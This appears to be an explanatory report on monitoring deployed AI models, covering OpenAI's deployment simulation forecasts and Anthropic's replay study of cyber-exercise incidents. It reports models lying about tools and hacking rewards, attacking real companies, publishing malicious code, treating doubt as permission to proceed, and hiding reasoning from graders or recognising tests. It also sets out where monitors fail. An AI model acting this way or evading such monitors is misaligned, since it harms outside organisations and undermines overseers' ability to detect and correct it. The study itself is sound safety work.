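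Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, developed a method that allows a look after every conversation. The monitor repeatedly bets that some feature is now more common than in a calibration set of earlier, normal conversations. After each new conversation, it multiplies its stake by

1 + λ(x − b)

where x is the value of the feature in the new conversation, b is its average in the calibration set and λ is the size of the bet. If nothing has changed and b is accurate, the stake on average neither grows nor shrinks, whatever the betting strategy. A large gain is therefore evidence of a change. The monitor can even switch to a more promising feature along the way, provided it chooses the feature before seeing the next conversation.

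Because a change can begin at any time, the monitor starts a new bet with a stake of 1 at every conversation and adds up the stakes. If it raises an alarm when the total reaches A, the average wait for a false alarm is at least A conversations. A shop with 10,000 conversations a day could set A at 300,000 and expect a false alarm no more than about once a month. Suppose the feature is a double refund, which normally occurs in 0.3% of conversations, and λ is 0.5. Each double refund multiplies a stake by 1.4985, and every other conversation multiplies it by 0.9985. If the rate rises to 1%, the total should typically reach 300,000 within about 5,000 conversations, or half a day.

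In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, calibration sets of only 30 cases kept false alarms under control, though the mathematical guarantee holds only as the set grows large. Thirty cases would be far too few for monitoring double refunds, because 91% of such sets would contain none. With none in the set, b would be zero, so the stakes could grow but never shrink, and the monitor would eventually raise an alarm even if the agent had not changed.

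### Steps that share a session or customer

The calculations so far treat runs as independent. Steps in one session often aren't, because they share a customer, a history and perhaps a faulty server. If n steps come from sessions of m steps each, and ρ is the correlation between steps in the same session, the steps are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 10,000 steps in 100 sessions and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 920. A clean test of this size would rule out only rates above roughly 0.33% per step, instead of 0.03%.

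A cluster bootstrap handles this without an estimate of ρ. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) combines one with the correction for grader error. The study compared pairs of reviews, and pairs that concern the same scientific paper aren't independent, so the researchers drew 82 papers at random from the 82 in the study, allowing repeats, and recalculated the flagged rate from all the pairs belonging to those papers. They also drew new values for the grader's error rates, to reflect their uncertainty, and applied the correction. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. The shop could do the same by drawing customers and keeping each customer's sessions together.

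### Failures too rare to appear

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million (1 − e^(−0.1)). For a 95% chance of seeing it, a developer would need to sample about 30 million conversations. Yet ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), so a failure that occurred once in 10 million messages would happen about 250 times a day.

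People may not recognise a new type of failure from a single example. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would find any new type of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. They allowed for up to ten new types and a 5% total risk of missing any of them, or 0.5% per type. A type that would appear 20 times on average has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, so the audit's detection limit was about 20 in 700,000 conversations, or 2.9 per 100,000. The true limit is higher if the audit can overlook a type that appears ten times.

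Developers can learn more from a limited number of reviews by checking suspicious runs more often and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose a million conversations contain 100 violations, and a risk score places 80 of them among the 10,000 most suspicious conversations. If people have time to read 10,000 conversations, a random sample would contain one violation on average. If they instead read 5,000 of the suspicious conversations and 5,000 of the rest, they would find about 40. Each suspicious conversation they read represents 2, and each of the others represents 198, so the estimate would usually be about 80. Roughly one sample in ten would include one of the 20 violations that the score missed, which would raise the estimate to about 278. The method is right on average, but most samples would include none of those 20. A perfect score would remove this problem, but *Label-Efficient Monitoring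 of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) notes that it would require knowing the labels in advance, which here means knowing which conversations contain violations.

When a method generates new answers, as resampling does, a developer can also guide the sampling while the model is writing. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* proposes devoting more of the sampling budget to partial answers that seem to be heading towards the rare event. This can help find failures that are improbable from a given prefix, but it can't find failures that depend on a tool or kind of request absent from all the recorded prefixes.

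## Can replaying real traffic predict behaviour before release?

A developer with logs from its current model can cut each conversation just before the model's answer, have an unreleased model answer instead, and count how often the new model misbehaves. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues used it to forecast how three ChatGPT models would behave, then compared the forecasts with the models' behaviour after release. When a kind of misbehaviour became much more or less common, the simulation usually predicted the direction of the change. But for GPT-5.4, the newest of the three, the simulation's estimates of the actual rates were no better overall than assuming that the model would misbehave as often as its predecessor.

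The method grew out of OpenAI's "production evaluations", which Williams, Raymond and Carroll described on the company's alignment blog in December 2025. The later paper used slightly refined versions of that work's categories of misalignment. By spring 2026, OpenAI was publishing such estimates in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) still called the method experimental and warned of significant biases in some estimates.

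### How deployment simulation works

The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest.
2. Let the unreleased model write the next turn, in an environment as close to production as possible.
3. Run an automated audit of the new answers to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
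4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grader's instructions for each kind, and count. The share of answers that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

If the online shop planned to give its refund agent a new model, it could cut off thousands of recent conversations after a customer's message and have the new model write the next turn. A turn includes every tool call the agent makes before it replies, so a double refund could show up in the test. But the old model wrote the agent's earlier turns, so a customer whom the new model would have annoyed at the start is still calm. The simulation also ends before the customer can respond to the new model.

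Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex, conversations with file attachments, and all traffic through OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to reach the models. The main results are therefore weak evidence about business agents like the shop's.

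The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine were mostly deception or evasion, such as inventing the results of a tool call or asking needless questions instead of doing the task.

### More common or less common?

OpenAI's usual pre-release check for harmful content uses difficult prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared this check with the simulation on nine kinds of harmful content across three releases, which gave 27 changes in rate to predict. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

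The two methods disagreed in only five of those 13 cases, and the simulation was right in all five. Three of the five concerned extremist content. No model had failed any of the difficult prompts on extremism, so that test showed no change and was counted as wrong each time. This is a weakness of a fixed set of prompts, but it accounts for much of the gap between the two methods. Without the extremism cases, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the difficult prompts score 7 out of 10.

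For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, which is close to guessing. The simulation's one large miss was for GPT-5.2, where it forecast a fall in sexual content but the real rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 turns.

### How accurate were the rates?

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and real rates across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases). The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a real rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7.

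The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are consistently a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate strongly with the real rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

Individual categories show more. These are some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 turns:

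| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting facts as true against its own reasoning | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

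Lying about tools became three times as common. The simulation predicted this increase almost exactly, while a developer relying on the old rate would have missed it. In the last three rows, however, the old rate was the more accurate forecast.

To test whether the simulation was better overall, the researchers preregistered two claims, publicly recording them and the test before seeing the results. They predicted that the simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than GPT-5.2's rates would, and better than an estimate from the difficult prompts. They scored every forecast by how improbable it made the real counts.

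If neither of two forecasts is better, the difference between their scores in each category is equally likely to favour either one. The researchers therefore reversed the signs of the differences in every possible combination and counted how often the average was at least as favourable to the simulation as the observed average. Against GPT-5.2's rates, the simulation had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but this happened in 66% of combinations (p = 0.66), so the test did not support the first claim.

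The second did somewhat better, but its history is complicated:

| Version of the forecasts | p against GPT-5.2's rates | p against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before GPT-5.4's release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before the team saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with errors corrected after the team saw the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts made before the release supported neither claim at the usual 5% level. The team then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts, which looked much better. After seeing the outcomes, it found two mistakes that had made the simulation look better than it was. One had weakened the estimates from the difficult prompts. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Because the corrections came late, Williams and colleagues don't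 treat the final 0.047 as confirmation. In its public summary, OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 predictions preregistered and doesn't mention this history.

The difficult prompts were also a weak baseline for predicting rates, since they measure failures on hard cases. The researchers converted the results into ordinary rates by fitting a line for each category through only three earlier models. GPT-5.4 failed none of the difficult prompts on non-violent crime, so its estimated rate was 0.7 per 100,000, while its actual rate was 11.4.

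Williams and colleagues put more weight on the 11 categories in which GPT-5.4's rate differed from GPT-5.2's by a factor of at least 1.5. In 8 of these, the simulation's forecast was closer to GPT-5.4's rate than GPT-5.2's rate was. The forecast was closer in only 3 of the 9 steadier categories, which they attribute partly to a fixed bias in the simulation. It's reasonable to care most about large changes, but this comparison favours the simulation, because the old rate is by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in all 11 categories. A developer also doesn't know before release which categories will change this much. In the remaining 3 of the 11, misbehaviour became more common but the simulation forecast a rate even lower than GPT-5.2's, an error that could lead a developer to release a model it should have held back.

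### Calculator hacking

The largest of these errors concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser tool as a calculator but acts as though it had done a search. Asked for 15% of 2,480, for instance, it might do the calculation in the browser tool and present the answer as something it had looked up. Even if the answer is correct, this misleads the user about its source. OpenAI classes this as a form of reward hacking.

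The habit first appeared in GPT-5.1, where it was the most common misbehaviour that OpenAI tracked. It was also the only significant new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in ChatGPT traffic from the four models. When they later ran their automated audit on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, it detected the habit, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. The replayed conversations came from GPT-5, before the habit appeared, so a replay can reveal a behaviour that is absent from the logs if the users' requests are of the kind that triggers it.

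That is one success, in hindsight, with a common behaviour. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages. An audit of a replay also can't use the user's reaction, which is a useful clue. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used language models to search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood worsened and then judge whether ChatGPT was at fault. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to break OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows. The fault became clear only when the user complained of losing all their data, and a simulation of a single turn would have stopped before then.

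For GPT-5.4, OpenAI knew what to look for but greatly underestimated the rate. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Chance can't explain a gap this large, because 200,000 replayed turns would produce about 70 cases at the real rate and about three at the forecast rate. Anyone who trusted the forecast would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved, when the rate had tripled since GPT-5.2.

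### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the replay environment differs from production, or because people ask the new model for different things than they asked the old one. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in the replay environment a second time, on conversations from its own deployment. This gives three rates to compare:

forecast / real rate = (forecast / second replay) × (second replay / real rate)

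The first factor compares older conversations with newer ones, with the model and the environment held fixed. The second compares the replay environment with production, with the model and the source of the conversations held fixed. The two can cancel and make the forecast right by luck, for example if the older conversations double the rate of some misbehaviour and the replay environment halves it.

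With a perfect environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This makes sense if most people wanted much the same from ChatGPT in March as in January, because the change in requests would then shift rates only moderately. A fault in the environment, however, can almost eliminate a behaviour. Calculator hacking depends on the browser tool, and if the replay software offers or handles that tool differently, the model may rarely misuse it. The researchers haven't established that this happened, but they have since fixed the software mismatch they suspect was the main cause.

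OpenAI regards this as good news, since engineers can repair an environment more easily than predict what users will do. But the small effect of using older conversations was measured on one pair of successive chat models. It could be much larger after a release that gives users a new tool, because the old logs would contain no requests for it. Using the most recent conversations helps with gradual changes, but not with the addition of a new tool.

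A developer can measure the second factor before the release by replaying the current model on its own recent conversations and comparing the result with the known rate. If calculator hacking nearly disappears in that replay, the forecast for the next model is unreliable too.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Governments and independent researchers rarely have access to a developer's logs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. The users got free access and agreed that their chats could be published without identifying details. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final answer in 100,000 of these conversations.

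Predictions from the WildChat replays were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The replays also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. This is surprisingly good for chats that were two to three years old. Calculator hacking appeared in GPT-5.1's new answers at a rate similar to that in deployment.

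Individual forecasts can be much further off. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran the same test with five models and found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Forecasts were worst in the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished unfinished work. Errors there were about 37 times as large as in the other categories, though a few extreme cases can dominate this raw measure. WildChat contains little that resembles an agent's work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

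Outsiders also can't usually see a model's full reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to detect deception. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though chance could explain the difference. The error grew more for some categories. Sheahan and Carroll found that it roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, as one would expect, because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

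Companies can't share their private logs with each other, but public conversations allow comparisons between their models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each answer contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. Both methods gave the same order for 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models.

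The two scores may agree because ordinary chats reveal something about how a model would behave when the stakes are high. Or they may agree because both mostly reflect common faults, such as invented facts and poor handling of instructions, in which case we can learn little from either about rare and dangerous behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll leave the question open. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. They repeated the test with a second judge and got almost the same order, but that judge was an OpenAI model too.

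An outside evaluator could therefore use WildChat to rank chat models and estimate roughly how often they fail in ordinary ways, but could not check the estimates. Calculating the 2.44 figure required OpenAI's private data. The figure might be worse for other companies' models, because WildChat's conversations all come from older OpenAI models.

### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) changed how OpenAI reported its forecasts. OpenAI replayed the same kind of traffic, recent GPT-5.5 conversations, with both GPT-5.5 and the new GPT-5.6 Sol, and compared the two simulated rates. A fault in the environment cancels out if it affects both models equally, but not if it suppresses a behaviour that only the new model has.

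OpenAI also published the check on the environment, in which it replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content, where the errors were mostly consistent with chance, and 1.5 for misalignment, where several were too large to be explained by chance. In the card, OpenAI listed four changes as statistically significant. Sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and bad responses on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. Concealed uncertainty would fall by 10%, and false claims of completed work by about 30%. OpenAI used a 10% significance level and didn't correct for the number of tests. If it tested about 20 categories, as it did for GPT-5.4, chance alone would produce about two such results.

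By then, OpenAI had already failed once to complete the last step of the method, checking the forecast after release. It had changed its simulation so much since April that it couldn't fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with GPT-5.5's later behaviour. It promised to prioritise this comparison in future cards. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the shift from difficult prompts to real traffic, but complained that changes of method had made many of the card's measurements impossible to compare with earlier ones. This is a serious problem for deployment simulation, because its main advantage over other tests is that anyone with the logs can later check whether the forecast was right.

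In the same cards, OpenAI applies the method to agents, using simulated tools and its employees' work with Codex. The graders sort misaligned actions by severity. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. In the GPT-5.5 simulation, such actions occurred in 0.01% of cases for both the old and the new model. GPT-5.5 showed slightly more misalignment overall, nearly all of it minor. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi read this as backsliding. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation showed more level-3 actions than for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored employees' real use of the model. This is some evidence that the method works for coding agents, though the card doesn't give figures for how closely the two increases matched.

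OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the largest improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each continued the same 54,218 Codex tasks. The graders flagged 73 of Sol's runs at level 3 or above (0.135%) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%). A split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Minor misalignment also fell, from 19.5% to 13.6% of tasks, although Astra searched for login credentials more often.

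The improvement is harder to interpret because Astra's reasoning more often showed awareness of a possible test. The card reports such awareness in 9.6% of Astra's simulated runs, compared with 2.8% of Sol's and 0.76% of the original traffic, which came from several models. The simulations were less realistic here than in ordinary chat, where realism had been a strength of the method. Astra still had 57% fewer level-3 flags after OpenAI removed every task in which either model showed such awareness, but this filter detects only awareness that a model puts into words.

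OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. The graders in this simulation relied on that reasoning to identify misalignment, so flags could have dropped partly because the graders missed more misbehaviour. This is less likely for openly destructive acts, which OpenAI's tests suggest a monitor can usually detect from the actions alone. For subtler misbehaviour, such as deliberately doing poor work, a lower forecast could mean that the model misbehaves less or that its reasoning reveals less of what it does.

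## What can replay show after an incident?

A developer that discovers a serious failure can search its logs for similar cases and replay the known ones to find the cause. Anthropic did both in 2026, after several of its models broke into real organisations' computers during tests that should have had no internet access. The company based its first explanation on reading the logs, but withdrew much of it after running replays.

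### The four incidents

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of text called the "flag". Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompt told each model it was in a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the practice networks. The prompt set no limits on where a model could look for the flag. The models also ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in released versions, because the exercises measure what a model can do without them.

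Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents, with runs that each took between about 10 and 34 hours:

| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outsider's machine after making its own target unreachable | Part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Real, but part of the exercise |
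| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system after its own target shut down, then stopped | Simulated, until it recognised a real company |

### Searching the logs

Anthropic began searching its test logs on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached Hugging Face's systems. The search covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. By the next day Anthropic had found three incidents, the oldest from April. It could at first contact only two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion, so the incidents might have stayed undiscovered without the logs.

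Anthropic used an AI agent to search so many transcripts quickly. The agent missed a batch from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the batch in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The batch contained the fourth incident, which had happened in January.

The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, sub-agent logs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first filter selected the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious.

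Finding the four incidents again is only weak evidence that the search would have found a fifth. A search that catches half of such incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), and the designers of this search already knew what the four looked like. A developer could get a better estimate by hiding invented incidents among ordinary transcripts and counting how many the search misses.

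The missed batch is a different problem, because the search did not include its logs. Before searching, a developer needs a list of every system that produces logs, including those of outside partners, and the number of runs in each, to check that the search covers them all. The list also has to show what each run could actually reach. Anthropic's prompts stated that there was no internet access, so anyone who sorted the runs by their prompts would have excluded runs that did have access. The second search avoided this by filtering for network addresses in the transcripts.

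Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its earlier work on monitoring had overlooked evaluations, especially those in outside partners' environments. It had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. The four incidents involved only seven runs, so a small random sample would probably have missed them all.

### The first explanation

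In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It concluded that the models believed the systems they attacked were simulated or part of the exercise, because the prompts contained a false statement and the models' reasoning often described the systems that way. Anthropic was also cautiously optimistic because the internal research model, the newest of the three models it had identified by then, stopped by itself once it recognised a real target.

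Both conclusions came from replay, and Mythos 5's run shows the method's limits. Early on, the model reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. When outside systems installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise. The model could have written this reasoning whether it had made an honest mistake or found a convenient excuse.

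### Replaying Mythos 5 with different evidence

To tell the two apart, researchers at Anthropic cut the Mythos 5 transcript, changed what the model had just seen and resampled. If the model acted as it did because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, evidence against that belief should have made those actions less common.

The replays started either at action 58, when the model was exploring which services it could reach, or at action 67, when it was about to commit to publishing the package. Some replays made the environment look more real, for instance by adding details of a genuine security certificate to a tool's output, and others made it look more fake. The model then continued for five turns, and a grader labelled what it said and did. In replays of more than one turn, a second Claude model simulated the tools.

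At action 67, the model said its target might be real in about 11% of replays without the realistic details and 88% with them. Yet it acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays either way. At action 58, it did so in roughly 74 to 89% of replays, and the realistic details again made no significant difference. In one replay, the model said it was looking at either the real package registry or a very complete simulation, and was proceeding "regardless".

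Stating plainly that the target was real had a much larger effect. The researchers added a line to the tool's output identifying the address as a live host on the public internet, not an emulation. With that line added, the model never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it. Mythos 5 therefore seems to have avoided targets it knew were real, but to have treated any remaining doubt as permission to continue.

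The researchers also suspected that the model kept going mainly because it had already started. Near the points where it took harmful actions, they inserted a message from the user stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope:

| Model turns between the reminder and the next action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

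Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". It may be smaller in a live run. The description suggests that the turns after the reminder came from the original recording. If so, the model was reading a history in which it had already ignored the reminder for up to three turns. This would rarely happen in a live run, because the model would usually have stopped as soon as the reminder arrived. The 40% is therefore better evidence about whether a model will return to an instruction it has begun to ignore than about how long a reminder lasts.

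Other tests examined whether the belief itself was reasonable. The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident, without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly described what it was seeing as real in only 1% of its actions.

The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Shortly after it committed to the package plan, it acknowledged this in about 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never did. It acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers promised that no operator would read the reply (27% of answers, compared with 13%). The answers depended on how they phrased the question, so these rates are less reliable than the trend. Tools for interpreting the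 model's internal activity showed some signs of doubt that it had not put into words, but Anthropic considers these results inconclusive by themselves.

### Similar attacks with different causes

The same method gave a different result for Opus 4.7, which had said in its reasoning that the company it attacked was real. In replays of the unedited transcript, the model took some action against the company's website about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years barely changed the rate, to 67%. A banner saying access was not permitted lowered it to 23%, and nearly all the remaining actions only read data. With a firmer note from the operator, the rate fell to zero.

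Opus 4.7 was therefore mistaken about what it was permitted to attack. It treated anything with the right name that it could reach from the exercise network as a permitted target, and it questioned this in only 1.5% of replays. Making test environments look more realistic would not have corrected this mistake.

The replays also made the internal research model's behaviour look less reassuring. When Anthropic resampled from the point at which the model had recognised a real company, it backed away within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never did so when a fictitious company name replaced the real one. The evidence that the company was real had some effect, but the original outcome was lucky. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If the same reasoning kept it going at each step, it might never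 stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

Giving the model a way to end the task made far more difference. In another set of replays, the instructions included a command for ending the task without penalty if a fault had made it impossible. In every one of these replays, the model gave up within four turns of discovering that its target had shut down. In the January incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times. Its first attempt failed because of a fault in Anthropic's scaffold, and the run continued until it had used up its token budget. For this incident at least, the scaffold was a major cause.

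### The revised explanation

On 31 August, Anthropic changed its account, attributing the incidents to poor operational security and two problems with the models' behaviour. In September, it named these problems biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The open connection was still the immediate cause, since the models could not have reached anyone without it.

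A separate test supports the revised account. In a similar exercise, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, so the access did not come from a misconfigured network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations.

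Replaying a run can identify the text that changes a model's actions, but not why training produced a model that responds this way. To investigate the cause, Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training logs. The model recognised a rule and then argued its way around it in about 3.4% of episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training. Most cases were mild, such as breaking an instruction because the tests wouldn't check it. Since the rate didn't rise, training doesn't seem to have rewarded the habit directly.

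Anthropic did find one decision it now regrets. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that reward the model for accepting that a task is impossible. Employees found the version without these exercises more usable, and it scored only slightly worse on the safety tests of the time, so Anthropic released it. Researchers later resumed training from a midpoint of Mythos 5's training, this time with a wider range of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the new model averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released one. Anthropic believes leaving out the exercises probably contributed to the problem, but it hasn't found a single root cause.

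Anthropic ran all these experiments itself. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can play it back, but resampling it requires access to the model. METR has an agreement to investigate the incidents independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. METR doesn't appear to have published any findings by early December 2026. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed a different Anthropic document for METR, using only that document (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

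### Would newer models do the same?

To find out whether its newer models would have behaved better, Anthropic gave them the older models' transcripts, cut just before a harmful action, and sampled one turn. These are the approximate shares of replays in which each model did not go ahead:

| Transcript | Model that produced it | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | 85% |
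| Internal research model | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17% | Just under 50% | 82% |

Mythos 5.1 held back more often than the original model in all three transcripts, while Opus 5 showed no improvement on the internal research model's transcript. But the new models were continuing a history that another model had written, which is more than 1,800 actions long in the Opus 4.7 transcript. Opus 5 might never have reached that point by itself, or it might have reached a worse one. A model may also continue a pattern of bad behaviour because it is already in the transcript. And one turn isn't enough to show whether a model that pauses would later resume.

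The absolute rates should also be read with caution. Mythos 5 went ahead in about 77% of these replays from action 67, but in the experiment with edited evidence it acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays from the same point. The two experiments presumably counted different things. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons within one experiment than in any single rate.

The researchers also rebuilt the situation from the beginning to avoid inherited histories. They used an automated auditor, an AI system that sets up a scenario, simulates the surrounding world and adapts as the tested model responds. The task was a capture-the-flag exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. They counted a run as severely harmful if the model took at least one action such as deceiving a person, planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system.

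In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Both newer models are a clear improvement on Mythos 5, but not on the models before it. Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company, took such actions in 22% of runs, and the released successor to the early Opus 4.6 did so in 21%. Some of the gap between the newer and older models could be chance.

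A second scenario used ordinary programming and data tasks that the model couldn't complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Here the improvement was more consistent. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The older Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, at 70%.

The third scenario was a simplified copy of the attack on Hugging Face, with easily exploited weaknesses so that the test measured willingness more than skill. None of Anthropic's released models carried out the attack. Researchers had also deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 in flawed exercises where it could earn rewards by cheating, and that version carried out the attack in 38% of runs. This is some evidence that flawed training exercises can lead to such attacks, though it doesn't establish that they caused the real incidents.

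The auditor may inflate the rates because it tries to provoke misbehaviour, and Anthropic expects a fixed test environment to produce fewer harmful actions. The company also doesn't know how often real users give agents impossible tasks or unclear permissions. As with OpenAI's difficult prompts, the 33% for Mythos 5.1 therefore can't be used to estimate the rate in ordinary use.

A harder objection is that a model is right when it calls the rebuilt scenario a simulation. A language model writes the auditor's messages, and they can read that way, so a model that notices this has good reason to think the scenario is simulated. In 76% of its severely harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in its reasoning. In the other 24%, it considered the infrastructure real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also took severely harmful actions only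 after stating that the environment was a simulation.

The results therefore can't show what the newer models would do if they believed their targets were real. They might behave well or find reasons to doubt the evidence, as Mythos 5 did on the real internet. Anthropic considers the behaviour worrying either way, since models can't reliably tell real targets from test ones. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

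### Which monitors would have caught the incidents?

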